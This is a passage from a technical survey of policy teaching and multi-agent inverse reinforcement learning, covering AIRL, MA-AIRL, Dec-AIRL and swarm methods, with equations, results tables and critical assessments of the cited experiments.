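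Elicitation also takes longer, since an incentive that works as expected may not be the best one. The interested party keeps the best result so far and continues until none of the remaining possible rewards would allow a result better by more than a chosen tolerance. In simulations of the child's walk home with up to 16 states, the most effective way of choosing guesses took fewer than 7 rounds on average for every problem size, though each average covers only ten random cases. With a known reward, computing an incentive took about 20 seconds for 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes for 20 states, which would rule out problems as large as a real neighbourhood.

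### Agents that bargain, and agents that are still learning

Elicitation assumes that the agent responds honestly to each offer. An agent that realises its refusals lead to better offers has a reason to refuse. In the two-state example, an agent that would accept 0.5 could turn down 1.01 to get 1.51. Zhang and colleagues argue that a sufficiently patient agent will still adopt the target behaviour in the end if it prefers any of the possible modified environments to the current one, because it doesn't want the interested party to give up. The interested party may still provide a larger incentive than the agent needed.

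The method also assumes that the agent can work out its best policy under each incentive. Liu and Ratliff (2024), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, point out that agents in many online marketplaces have to learn about the environment and sometimes explore. They study such an agent when it receives incentives for choosing particular options. An exploring agent may choose an option it doesn't prefer, so the interested party can't derive a reliable inequality from every choice.

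Several agents with unknown rewards would be easier to handle if they didn't interact, because each would respond separately to a single offer made to everyone. In the original example, an incentive of 0.7 would show that the second agent's preference for state 0 is at most 0.7 and the first agent's is at least 0.7. If the agents interact and are also learning, the interested party has to work out whether an agent changed its behaviour because of the incentive or because the others changed theirs. The group might also take a long time to settle after each offer, and the behaviour it settles on could depend on the order of the offers.

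### Changing how the environment works

An outsider can change parts of the environment other than the rewards. In *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) leave the agent's reward alone and change the transition probabilities. They compare this to putting training wheels on a child's bicycle. Promising the child sweets may make them try harder, but it doesn't make the bicycle easier to ride.

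In this model, the agent repeatedly improves its policy, and the teacher adjusts the environment between improvements. The agent doesn't know about the teacher and plans as if the current environment will last. The teacher's objective penalises both the agent's deviation from the target behaviour and the environment's deviation from its original state.

Rabinovich and colleagues use a 2×2 grid to show a limit of state incentives. The agent should travel from the lower-left square up, across and down to the lower-right square, and stay there. For the agent to stay there and not stop earlier, the last square must be worth more than the others. But that square is right next to the starting square, so if moves succeed reliably, the agent will go there directly. Changing the transition probabilities can make the direct move unattractive. Rewarding actions could also solve the problem, so the limit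 is specific to state incentives.

On a 4×4 grid with hills, the teacher reduced the number of improvements the agent needed to find the shortest path from four to three. It also led the agent to avoid the centre and travel around the edge, which took four improvements. The teacher's total cost was 2.1 for the shortest path and 7.2 for the detour. In the final terrain, the squares to avoid became something like a hole that the agent would have struggled to leave.

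### Which groups an outsider can influence

A website owner is well placed to use policy teaching, because one change to the site reaches every visitor and the server records how they respond. Visitors who only read pages barely affect one another, as Dufton and Larson assume, but that assumption rules out self-organising systems in the strict sense. A site where users post content, one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, is closer to such a system. Users may post more when others reply, so the effects of an incentive given to a few could spread to many. The owner can still use incentives, but a programme that treats each user separately would predict the effects badly.

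No single driver in a road network knows all the traffic, but the network's operator can influence every driver through tolls and speed limits. Because drivers interact through congestion, the operator usually wants them to spread out. A single target policy would send every driver with the same destination down the same road, and an incentive strong enough to move them all to a quieter road would move the congestion there too. The operator needs to predict the equilibrium after incentives change, including how each driver responds to the others.

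The method is of little use for a flock of starlings. The reward that might explain flocking depends on each bird's position relative to its neighbours, and an outsider has no practical way to give a bird an incentive to fly closer to another. Putting out food could change where the birds go, but it would do so by changing the value of places. The linear programme also needs the birds' rewards as an input, which the analyst is still trying to find.

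## One reward for a team, learned by adversarial training

Most of the methods described so far need a list of every global state and the transition probabilities between them. Such a list is impossible for a robot arm whose joint angles vary continuously. Adversarial IRL uses two neural networks instead. One controls a simulated agent, the learner, and the other is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The analyst needs demonstrations and a simulator for training the learner, but not the transition probabilities.

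The method does maximum entropy IRL on a large scale. Calculating a trajectory's probability in the maximum entropy model requires summing the exponential of total reward over all possible trajectories. With four actions and 50 steps, there are about $10^{30}$ action sequences. Adversarial training instead estimates the sum from the trajectories that the learner produces.

### Telling the expert from the learner

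Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the version that later work extended to teams, known as AIRL. The learner follows a policy $\pi$. A second network, the discriminator, receives pairs of states and actions from both the expert and the learner, and estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

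The analyst knows $\pi(a \mid s)$, so the only unknown is the function $f$. Training alternates between adjusting $f$ so that the discriminator classifies the pairs better and improving the learner's policy using the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$. This reward simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the learner maximises $f$ plus a bonus for randomness.

Suppose that on the first move from state 0 in the two-state world, the expert goes to state 1 nine times in ten, while the learner starts by choosing at random. If both make the same number of moves, the expert accounts for $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, or 64 per cent, of the moves to state 1. The discriminator outputs this fraction when $\exp f = 0.9$. For moves to state 0, the correct value is $\exp f = 0.1$. The difference in $f$ is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, which is also what maximum entropy IRL gave for this behaviour. A learner that maximises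 $f$ plus the bonus on this one move will go to state 1 nine times in ten, like the expert. The discriminator's best output is then 0.5 for either move, but $f$ keeps its two different values.

This is the main advantage over generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL also trains a discriminator against a learner, but doesn't use the formula above. If training succeeds, GAIL's discriminator returns 0.5 for every pair, so the analyst gets a good policy but no reward.

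### Separating the reward from the environment

At the end of training, $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. Fu and colleagues show that this is the expert's advantage function, which measures how good an action is in the long run compared with the value of the state. $f$ therefore depends on how the environment works as well as on what the expert wants.

For example, suppose the agent in the two-state world moves by pressing buttons, and the right-hand button leads to state 1. The expert likes state 1 and usually presses right, so $f$ gives a high reward for pressing right. If an engineer swaps the wires, an agent trained on the expert's true reward will learn to press left, but one trained on $f$ will keep pressing right and end up in state 0.

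The general problem is reward shaping. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from demonstrations whether a learned reward includes such a term. If the learned reward attaches the term to actions, as with the buttons, the reward becomes misleading when those actions lead to different states.

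Fu and colleagues' solution is to split $f$ into a reward $g$ and a shaping term built from a second function $h$:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The analyst keeps $g$ and discards $h$. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ equals that reward up to a constant. The proof also requires every pair of states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The two-state world satisfies this condition, but a game with strict turns does not, because no position can lead in one step to both a position where White moves and one where Black moves.

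Fu and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards still worked after the environment changed. In a maze whose walls had moved, only agents trained on a state-only $g$ consistently reached the goal. They also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". When trained on the state-only reward, it learned to crawl forward and scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied by GAIL.

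Restricting the reward to states can make imitation worse. In an unchanged task with a simulated running cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, while a version whose reward could also depend on actions scored 1,840, slightly above the expert's 1,811. Choosing the method that best imitated the expert would therefore have meant choosing the reward that is less likely to work if the task changes.

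### One discriminator for each agent

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended AIRL to Markov games. Their method, MA-AIRL, needs a solution concept that allows for mistakes, since agents at a Nash equilibrium never choose an inferior action. They propose the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a one-shot game, the agents take turns to revise their actions, and agent $i$ chooses action $a_i$ with probability

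$$P_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, r_i(a_i, a_{-i}))}{\sum_{a'_i} \exp(\lambda\, r_i(a'_i, a_{-i}))},$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the others' current actions. The number $\lambda$ measures how rational the agents are, and corresponds to 1 divided by the temperature $\tau$ in a quantal response equilibrium. The equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions if the revisions continue indefinitely. For a Markov game, Yu and colleagues apply the same procedure at each step, working backwards from the last one.

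This distribution is always unique. In the game that gives two agents a reward of 1 for matching, with $\lambda = 4$, an agent matches the other's current choice with probability 0.982. In the long run, the agents are both on A 49.1 per cent of the time, both on B equally often, and mismatched otherwise. The quantal response equilibrium had three solutions with the same $\lambda$. Unlike in that equilibrium, each agent here can respond to the other's current choice. Agents who choose at the same moment without a common signal can't produce this pattern. If each chose A half the time, they would match only half the time.

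When the agents share one reward $r$ in a one-shot game, the probability of a joint action is proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$. The team then behaves like a central controller that occasionally makes mistakes. This model poorly describes the two colleagues stuck with the old file format, because with $\lambda = 4$ and their true rewards, both would use the new format about 98 per cent of the time.

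The long-run distribution usually has no simple formula, so Yu et al. replace the probability of each joint action with the product of the probabilities of each agent's action given what the others did. They prove that this gives the right estimate as the number of demonstrations grows, provided the demonstrations come from the assumed equilibrium. For two colleagues who always use the old format, the product only compares that choice with one of them switching alone, so it leaves the same gap as a Nash equilibrium.

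MA-AIRL gives each agent its own policy and its own discriminator, both trained as in AIRL. The theory allows agent $i$'s reward to depend on all agents' actions, but the discriminator in the published algorithm uses only the state, the agent's own action and the next state. Each policy depends only on the state. The algorithm can therefore learn a reward for coordination only if the states show whether the agents coordinated.

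Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with multi-agent GAIL (MA-GAIL), a 2018 method by Song and colleagues that also uses one discriminator per agent. In the navigation task, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In the communication task, a speaker guides a listener to one landmark. The experts were agents trained on known rewards, and each method learned from 200 expert episodes of 50 steps.

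| Task and measure | Expert | MA-AIRL | MA-GAIL | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: total reward | −43.2 | −47.5 | −52.8 | −391.3 |
| Communication: total reward | −12.7 | −12.7 | −12.8 | −125.8 |
| Navigation: correlation with true reward | – | 0.88 | 0.56 | – |
| Communication: correlation with true reward | – | 0.85 | 0.61 | – |

Both methods closed at least 97 per cent of the gap between random and expert behaviour, but their learned rewards differed considerably. In navigation, the correlation for MA-GAIL started high and fell sharply during training, as expected when a discriminator's output approaches 0.5 everywhere. In a third task, where one agent tries to keep another away from a target, the average correlation was 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL.

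MA-AIRL learned highly correlated rewards for the agents in the first two tasks, without prior information that they shared a reward. An analyst could use such a correlation as a rough test for a common team reward, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because robots that compete for one charger would also have similar rewards.

### Training with everyone's observations

In many teams, agents can't observe the global state. Centralised training with decentralised execution allows for this by using more information during training than the agents will have afterwards. Each agent's policy uses only its local observation, while a separate network, the critic, uses everyone's observations and actions to estimate how much reward a joint action will lead to. The agents don't need the critic to act, so the analyst discards it after training.

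The analyst, rather than the agents, now needs global knowledge. The analyst must have recordings of what every agent perceived and did at each moment, and a way for all the learners to practise together. For a shoal of fish, the analyst would have to work out what each fish could perceive. A realistic simulator of the whole shoal is harder to obtain, though offline methods such as MA-UITD don't need a simulator.

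The critic can also become a bottleneck as the team grows, because its input includes every agent. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, by Jeon and colleagues (2020), addresses this with a shared critic that learns which teammates matter for each decision. Their method, MA-DAAC, also reuses old trajectories instead of discarding them after each update. They tested it with up to 16 agents in a task where stationary towers send messages that guide rovers to their destinations.

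Jeon and colleagues compared separate discriminators, each using one agent's observations and actions, with a joint discriminator that uses all agents' observations and actions. The two approaches differed little in small tasks, but with 8 to 16 agents the separate discriminators learned from far fewer interactions. This is surprising because no separate discriminator can check directly whether the agents are coordinating.

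Jeon and colleagues suggest that coordination still emerges because the critic uses joint information and because they sample all the experts' observations and actions from the same moment, so the samples show how the experts coordinated.

The argument about sampling is weak because, if the discriminators share no inputs or parameters, what each one learns on average depends only on its own agent's data. Pairing one expert's data with another's from a different recording would make no difference. Suppose two experts always match, choosing A in half the recordings and B in the other half, and neither observes anything about the other. Two learners who choose independently at random would each look the same as their expert to a separate discriminator, but they would match only half the time. A joint discriminator would detect the mismatches. The critic can't fix this, because it only predicts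 the rewards that the discriminators provide. Separate discriminators can teach coordination when each agent's observations include enough about its teammates, such as their positions.

Local observations also make it harder to learn a reward that works in new environments. Fu and colleagues learned such rewards by ignoring actions, but Jeon and colleagues found that separate discriminators may fail when they do this. In the communication task, the speaker observes only the colour of the target landmark, which stays the same throughout an episode, so a separate discriminator that ignores the speaker's messages can't distinguish a helpful speaker from an unhelpful one. A joint discriminator can, because the message appears in the listener's next observation, but joint discriminators learn slowly in large teams. Jeon and colleagues leave open how to learn rewards that both scale to large teams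 and work in new environments.

They also could not reproduce the high correlations that Yu and colleagues reported, which they say may be due to differences in implementation. Since rewards with a low correlation could still produce expert behaviour, they preferred a different test. They trained new agents on each learned reward and measured

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{score}_i - \text{random score}_i}{\text{expert score}_i - \text{random score}_i},$$

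which is 0 for random behaviour and 1 for behaviour as good as the experts'. In the rover task, rewards from MA-DAAC did better on this test than those from MA-AIRL, though the scores fell as the number of agents grew.

Retraining is a better test than correlation for an analyst who wants agents that perform well. But the new agents were trained in the original environment, where the reward for pressing the right-hand button also produces perfect behaviour.

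### One reward with room for individual differences

Learning a separate reward for every agent is impractical on a motorway, where cars come and go and there may be only a few seconds of data for each. In *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, Gruver, Song and colleagues (2020) instead learn one reward function that every agent applies to its own situation. The reward $r(s, a_i \mid z_i)$ also depends on a hidden number or list of numbers $z_i$ that allows for differences between agents and might distinguish a hurried driver from a patient one.

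The demonstrations do not include $z_i$, so another network estimates it from the agent's trajectory. The policy and the discriminator both take $z_i$ as input. An extra training term rewards the policy for reproducing the trajectory from which the network estimated $z_i$. Without this term, the policy could ignore $z_i$ and treat all drivers alike. The same set of networks then works for any number of agents.

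Gruver and colleagues used recordings of cars on German motorways and of aircraft near airports. They compared the method with a version without $z_i$ and measured how far the generated trajectories were from the real ones.

| Data | Average error without $z_i$ | Average error with $z_i$ | Final error without $z_i$ | Final error with $z_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 5.03 m | 4.93 m | 5.68 m | 5.61 m |
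| Airspace | 670 m | 596 m | 808 m | 785 m |

The average error fell by 2 per cent for cars and 11 per cent for aircraft. These gains are small, and Gruver and colleagues don't report how uncertain they are. They compared their method only with a version of it that lacks $z_i$, so the table doesn't show whether adversarial learning predicts traffic better than a simpler method.

It also does not show what $z_i$ means. A driver may move to the right-hand lane because they dislike speed or because they are about to leave the motorway. The trajectory can be the same in both cases, so $z_i$ may encode a destination rather than a preference. Gruver and colleagues acknowledge that a learned reward is hard to verify when nobody knows the true one. Their plot of the reward around a car is consistent with a driver who wants to change lanes.

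### A common reward for a human and a robot

Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023), in *Dec-AIRL*, learn one reward for the whole team. They want a robot to watch two people work together and then take the place of one of them. They use a decentralised Markov decision process, in which each agent knows only its own local state. One discriminator receives the joint states and actions and provides the common reward. During training, a critic uses the global state, but each agent's policy uses only that agent's local state.

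They illustrate the need for local policies with an example of people sorting onions on a conveyor belt. Each person picks up an onion, inspects it, and either puts it in a bin or returns it to the belt. The recording includes each person's judgement of their own onion, so a method based on the global state can use that judgement. A robot that replaces one sorter sees the other sorter's onion only from its own side and may judge it wrongly. If the robot expects the person to bin an onion but the person returns it, both may reach for the belt at the same moment.

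The training data came from four pairs of people, each of whom sorted ten batches of ten onions. Cameras facing each person supplied about 25,000 joint state-action pairs. Across 2,304 states, Dec-AIRL's policy led to 27 conflicts, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL, an imitation method that also assumes access to the global state.

Suresh and colleagues then tested two policies on a real robot working beside a person, in five sessions of ten onions per policy. They report that the team found 75 per cent of the blemished onions with Dec-AIRL and 60 per cent with MA-AIRL, while two people together found all of them. In average counts rounded to whole onions, the robot teams binned three blemished onions per session under either method, and the percentages differ because each session had four blemished onions with Dec-AIRL and five with MA-AIRL. The experiment therefore gives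 little evidence that Dec-AIRL made the team better at sorting, though the reduction in conflicts is more convincing.

A simulated task, in which a robot arm feeds a patient, produced a larger difference. The following averages are from 100 episodes:

| Method | Steps to finish | Unwanted contacts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108.0 |
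| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

In this test, Suresh and colleagues added a small error to the patient's recorded position, since a real robot would not know it exactly. MA-AIRL and Co-GAIL had trained with perfect information about the patient, so their policies relied on the inputs that the error affected. The test shows that a robot should not depend on information it won't have, but it doesn't show that Dec-AIRL found a better reward. To test that, one could give MA-AIRL the same local policies, as Jeon and colleagues did, or train new local policies on each method's learned reward.

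### Teams whose members come and go

*Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suresh, Jain and colleagues, 2024) extends Dec-AIRL to teams whose members can join or leave during the task. For example, a person helping a robot assemble a table may be needed only for the screws. The model adds a label $c$ for which agents are currently in the team. The reward $R(s, a, c)$ depends on this label, so it can include a penalty for having another member present. The model also adds probabilities for how the team changes, for example after the robot calls for help.

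They compared the extended method, oDec-AIRL, with the original in two simulated tasks. In one, firefighters put out three fires on a 3×3 grid. In the other, a robot and a person assemble a table.

| Task | Method | Average steps each member was present | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, two agents | oDec-AIRL | 18.1 and 13.1 | 32.2 |
| Fires, two agents | Dec-AIRL | 16.9 and 16.9 | 30.4 |
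| Fires, three agents | oDec-AIRL | 12.4, 9.3 and 8.3 | 37.9 |
| Fires, three agents | Dec-AIRL | 10.3 each | 35.7 |
| Table assembly | oDec-AIRL | robot 19.6, human 13.2 | 4.1 |
| Table assembly | Dec-AIRL | 16.3 each | 1.7 |

With oDec-AIRL, the person spent 19 per cent less time on the table but the robot took 20 per cent longer. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the person's time matters, and the reward in these tasks penalised using it. Dec-AIRL could not have saved any of the person's time, because in its model every member is present from start to finish. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of letting people join late, rather than a better way of learning rewards.

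In a pilot study, six people each assembled the table twice with a real robot, and every attempt succeeded. Suresh and colleagues report an average saving of 18 per cent of the person's time. They calculated this by comparing the time after the robot called for help with the total time for the same attempt. They did not test having the person present throughout, which might have been quicker overall.

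The label $c$ also limits the method to small teams. Each agent's policy depends on which members are present. Three possible members can form seven different teams, while 100 can form about $10^{30}$, and a member of a large swarm cannot know which team it is in.

### Does matching behaviour show that the reward is right?

Fu and colleagues' experiments suggest that imitating an expert well doesn't guarantee learning a reward that works in a changed environment. AIRL and GAIL imitated their experts about equally well in unchanged environments, but only the state-only version of AIRL learned a reward that worked reliably after the maze or the ant had changed. The multi-agent methods have not passed a comparable test. Yu and colleagues measured correlations, Jeon and colleagues retrained agents in the original environment, and the studies of human-robot teams evaluated policies.

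The problem is worse for a team, because replacing a teammate changes the environment for the other agents. Suppose two colleagues always use the old file format. A discriminator that takes only one colleague's choices as input will learn a reward for using that format. A new employee trained on this reward will keep using the old format even with a partner who can open only the new one. If the true reward is for matching formats, the employee should switch.

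Dec-AIRL learns one reward for both colleagues' choices, which can represent a preference for matching. This reward doesn't show whether the colleagues value any match or only the old format. Recordings of people who worked with several different partners would help distinguish the two.

Suresh and colleagues came closest to such a test when they put their onion-sorting robot beside people it had not watched. But the robot used the policy it had already learned, so they tested that policy rather than the reward. To test the reward, a researcher would change a teammate or the layout of the task, train new agents on the learned reward, and compare them with agents trained on the true reward and with agents that copied the original behaviour. This is easy in simulation, because the true reward is known. For human teams, the researcher could learn the reward from one arrangement of the conveyor,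 use it to predict how people would sort with another, and then watch them sort to check the prediction.

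## One local reward for a whole swarm

Most multi-agent methods become harder to use as the group grows, because each new agent adds another reward to infer or another network to train. Šošić and colleagues avoid this by studying only swarms, which they define as groups of interchangeable agents that each respond to their own neighbourhood. They look for one reward function that every agent applies to its own local observation, so each extra agent in a recording provides more data about that reward.

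### The swarMDP

The swarMDP model has $N$ copies of one prototype agent, which has sets of local states, observations and actions. The agent's reward $R(o)$ and its policy $\pi(o)$, which selects its action, depend only on its current observation $o$. A transition model $T$ gives the probability of each next global state after a joint action, and an observation model $\xi$ specifies what every agent observes in each global state. For a fish, the local state might be its position and heading, and the observation might be the angle between its heading and the average heading of its neighbours, in which case the fish doesn't observe its own position.

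If two agents exchange local states, they must also exchange observations, and the probabilities of what happens next must stay the same apart from the exchanged names. In symbols, every reordering $\sigma$ of the agents must satisfy

$$\xi(\sigma(s)) = \sigma(\xi(s)), \qquad T(\sigma(s') \mid \sigma(s), \sigma(\mathbf{a})) = T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}).$$

Suppose three robots stand in a line at 0, 1 and 5 metres, and each counts the other robots within two metres. Their counts are 1, 1 and 0. If the first and third robots swap places, the counts become 0, 1 and 1, as the condition requires. A robot with a longer-range sensor would break the condition, and so would a leader that the others recognise and follow.

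A swarMDP is less like a standard Dec-POMDP than a Markov game in which identical players each see part of the state. Šošić and colleagues describe it as a type of Dec-POMDP, but the standard definition, which *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) sets out, has a single reward for the whole team. In a swarMDP, a fish in the middle of the shoal can earn a high reward while a fish at the edge earns a low one. *Local Communication Protocols for Learning Complex Swarm Behaviors with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and *Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems* (2017) later kept the identical agents but used a reward that depends on the global state. Identical agents can therefore have either a common team reward or separate rewards calculated with the same function.

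### Why all agents have the same local value

The private value $V^{(n)}(s \mid \pi)$ is the expected discounted reward that agent $n$ collects from global state $s$ onwards when everyone follows $\pi$. The agent can't calculate this value, because it doesn't know $s$. Šošić and colleagues therefore define a local value, which averages the private value over the global states that the agent might be in, given its observation at time $t$:

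$$V_t^{(n)}(o \mid \pi) = \sum_s P_t(s \mid o^{(n)} = o, \pi)\, V^{(n)}(s \mid \pi).$$

Their Proposition 1 says that this value is the same for every agent, provided that the distribution of starting states treats all agents alike. To prove it, take agents 1 and 2, and let $\sigma(s)$ be the global state $s$ with their local states exchanged. Agent 1 observes in $s$ what agent 2 observes in $\sigma(s)$, so they earn the same reward there. Since everyone follows the same policy and the transition model respects the exchange, any future that starts from $s$ is as probable as the same future with the two agents exchanged, starting from $\sigma(s)$. Agent 1 collects in one what agent 2 collects in the other, so

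$$V^{(1)}(s \mid \pi) = V^{(2)}(\sigma(s) \mid \pi).$$

The starting distribution gives $s$ and $\sigma(s)$ the same probability, and the transition model keeps their probabilities equal at every later time. It follows that

$$P_t(s \mid o^{(1)} = o, \pi) = P_t(\sigma(s) \mid o^{(2)} = o, \pi).$$

Each term in agent 1's average therefore equals a term in agent 2's average. Since $\sigma(s)$ runs through all the global states as $s$ does, the two sums contain the same terms and are equal.

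The proposition implies that two agents with the same observation at the same time have the same expected future reward. Agents may still earn different rewards at any given moment.

The local value can still change over time. Soon after a random start, a fish aligned with its neighbours is probably in a small patch of order, whereas later it is probably in an ordered shoal. The second part of Proposition 1 gives sufficient conditions for the local value to converge, including that the global state converges with probability 1. Fish that keep swimming never satisfy this condition. But if the number of global states is finite, it is enough that the probabilities of the states converge and that the observation keeps a positive probability. It is therefore plausible that the local value converges in a flock, even though the proposition does not cover that case.

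### Using a single-agent method

Many IRL algorithms repeat three steps. They find a good policy for the current reward, estimate that policy's value, and adjust the reward by comparing the result with the expert. Only the first two steps depend on how the environment works. Šošić and colleagues adapt those two to swarms and take the third from an existing single-agent method. In their experiments, the third step comes from Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method, with the reward $R(o) = w \cdot \phi(o)$.

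Because all agents have the same expected total for each feature, the analyst can estimate the feature expectations by averaging over the whole swarm:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_N}{N}, \qquad m_n = \phi(o_0^{(n)}) + \gamma\,\phi(o_1^{(n)}) + \gamma^2\,\phi(o_2^{(n)}) + \dots$$

Here $o_t^{(n)}$ is what agent $n$ observes at step $t$, and $m_n$ is its discounted total for each feature. The estimate uses only what the agents observed, so the analyst doesn't need to record their actions. A single recording of a large swarm can be enough to make the estimate.

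A recording of 200 agents provides less information than 200 independent recordings, because neighbours influence one another. If the correlation between pairs of agents' totals averaged only 0.05, the recording would provide about as much information as 18 independent agents. Šošić and colleagues used 10,000 simulations of a flock to measure how much one agent's heading reveals about another's. They found that the dependence falls as more links separate the two agents, and is higher when agents interact over a longer range.

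Averaging makes the estimate more precise, but extra identical agents still don't rule out any reward that fits the true feature expectations.

### Learning with a greedy group and an exploring group

Finding a policy for a given reward is still a multi-agent problem, because changing the shared policy changes every agent's surroundings. Šošić and colleagues use a function $Q(o, a \mid \pi)$, the expected return to an agent that observes $o$, takes action $a$ once and then follows $\pi$, while all other agents follow $\pi$ throughout. This expected return is an average over global states after the swarm has settled into its long-run behaviour. They look for a policy that always picks the action with the highest $Q$ when all other agents follow it too.

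One could run the swarm until it settles, estimate $Q$, update the policy and start again. This would be slow, and a swarm in which everyone follows the policy provides no information about other actions. Heterogeneous Q-learning solves both problems by temporarily dividing the swarm into two groups. Greedy agents take the action that currently looks best, while exploring agents act at random. After each step, every agent's experience updates a single shared table:

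$$\hat Q(o,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat Q(o,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(o',a')\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent received, $o'$ is its next observation and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In the experiments, half the agents explore at the start. The number of explorers and the learning rate both fall to zero over 200 iterations, so all agents end up following the same policy.

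The exploring group helps the swarm learn what to do in unusual situations, such as when one agent faces the opposite way from well-aligned neighbours. An agent that can turn at most 60 degrees per step needs at least three steps to get into this position. If every agent explored independently on one step in ten, a given agent would explore three times in a row with probability 0.001, and its neighbours would also have to stay aligned during those steps. An agent in the exploring group explores on every step, while its greedy neighbours stay aligned.

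Šošić and colleagues have no proof that the algorithm converges, although it did in all their simulations. Even if it converges, the values may be wrong, because the update treats the next observation as if it contained everything relevant to the future. Suppose one fish is in a large shoal and another is in an aligned pair about to meet a shoal going the other way. Both observe zero misalignment, so the update assigns them the same future value, even if their earlier observations differed.

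Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for the maximum-margin method doesn't hold here either. It requires the best policy for each reward the algorithm tries, measured from the start of the task, but heterogeneous Q-learning trains policies for good long-run behaviour. With the discount factor of 0.9 used for the simulated flock, the first 22 steps carry about 90 per cent of the weight in the feature expectations. The analyst therefore mainly compares how swarms become ordered, using policies trained for how they behave afterwards.

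### The Vicsek model

The first experiment uses the Vicsek model, a standard simulation of flocking from physics. Two hundred particles move at a constant speed of 0.1 per step in a square with side length 1. A particle that leaves on one side re-enters on the opposite side. At each step, every particle adopts the average heading of all particles within a radius of 0.1, including itself, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If the particles were spread evenly, each would have about six neighbours.

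Šošić and colleagues gave each learning agent one observation, the angle between its own heading and the local average. They divided this angle into 36 bins of 10 degrees, with one feature per bin. They allowed 13 turns, from −60 to 60 degrees in steps of 10, so the table for $Q$ has 468 entries. If each iteration is one step of the swarm, 200 agents provide 40,000 updates in 200 iterations, an average of about 85 per entry, although some observations are much more common than others.

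The demonstration was a single run with all 200 tracks. The learned reward, averaged over 100 experiments, was highest for agents aligned with their neighbours. New agents trained on this reward formed a flock much as the expert particles did. On their project page, Šošić and colleagues note that the learned flock moved in a different direction from the demonstration. The agents observe only relative headings, so this difference is not an error.

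The paper compares policies by the order of the flock, which is the length of the average velocity vector divided by the particles' speed. Order is 1 when all particles move in the same direction and close to 0 when their headings are random. The expert did best, followed by agents trained on the learned reward, on a reward estimated from a single track, and on a hand-made reward. Agents that followed random policies did worst. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the values.

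The gap between the whole-swarm and single-track estimates is good evidence that averaging helps. The comparison with the hand-made reward is less convincing, because that reward was positive only in the bin within 5 degrees of perfect alignment. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 degrees would move a perfectly aimed particle out of this bin about 62 per cent of the time. A reward that increased smoothly as misalignment fell would have been just as easy to write and probably easier to learn from.

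The comparison also leaves out a simpler method, which is to tabulate the most common turn after each of the 36 observations and copy it. An analyst who has the tracks could do this without inferring a reward. A reward is more useful than this table only if it also predicts behaviour under new conditions, such as a different speed or an obstacle, and Šošić and colleagues tested the policies only in the original system.

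They also point out that the Vicsek model has no true reward to compare with the learned one, since its particles follow an averaging rule. A simulation where agents minimise known costs would allow that comparison. Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, report that their method recovered the true costs in a simulation of self-propelled particles.

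### The Ising model

The second experiment uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnetism. It has a 100 × 100 grid of atoms, each with a spin of +1 or −1. Each atom interacts with the 24 other atoms in the 5 × 5 square around it, and its energy is the number of those atoms with the opposite spin. Each atom observes only its own energy and can either keep or flip its spin.

The expert atoms adopt the majority spin among their neighbours. For example, an atom with 15 neighbours of opposite spin flips, which lowers its energy to 9 if the neighbours don't change. The swarm's total energy measures success, and it is zero only when all the spins agree. Šošić and colleagues report that, as in the Vicsek model, the learned reward does better than both the single-agent estimate and the hand-made reward.

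The learned reward was neutral for atoms with very high energy, even though the swarm's goal is to lower its energy. Šošić and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because nearly all of such an atom's neighbours have the opposite spin, so a single flip would align it with them. The neutral reward could also simply reflect a lack of data about these atoms. If the spins start at random, fewer than one atom in a thousand has 20 or more opposite neighbours. The maximum-margin method gives little weight to a feature that is rare under both the expert's policy and the policies it is compared with.

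Šošić and colleagues also state that the expert's rule is guaranteed to reach a local minimum of energy. This is true if atoms update one at a time, but their atoms all update at once. Suppose the grid wraps round at the edges and has alternating stripes of +1 and −1, each two atoms wide. Every atom then has 9 neighbours with its own spin and 15 with the opposite spin, so all 10,000 atoms flip. This swaps the stripes, and the atoms all flip again at every later step, so the grid never reaches a local minimum. This is very unlikely to happen across a whole grid that starts at random, so it probably had no effect on the experiment.

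### Rewards that work globally and rewards that work locally

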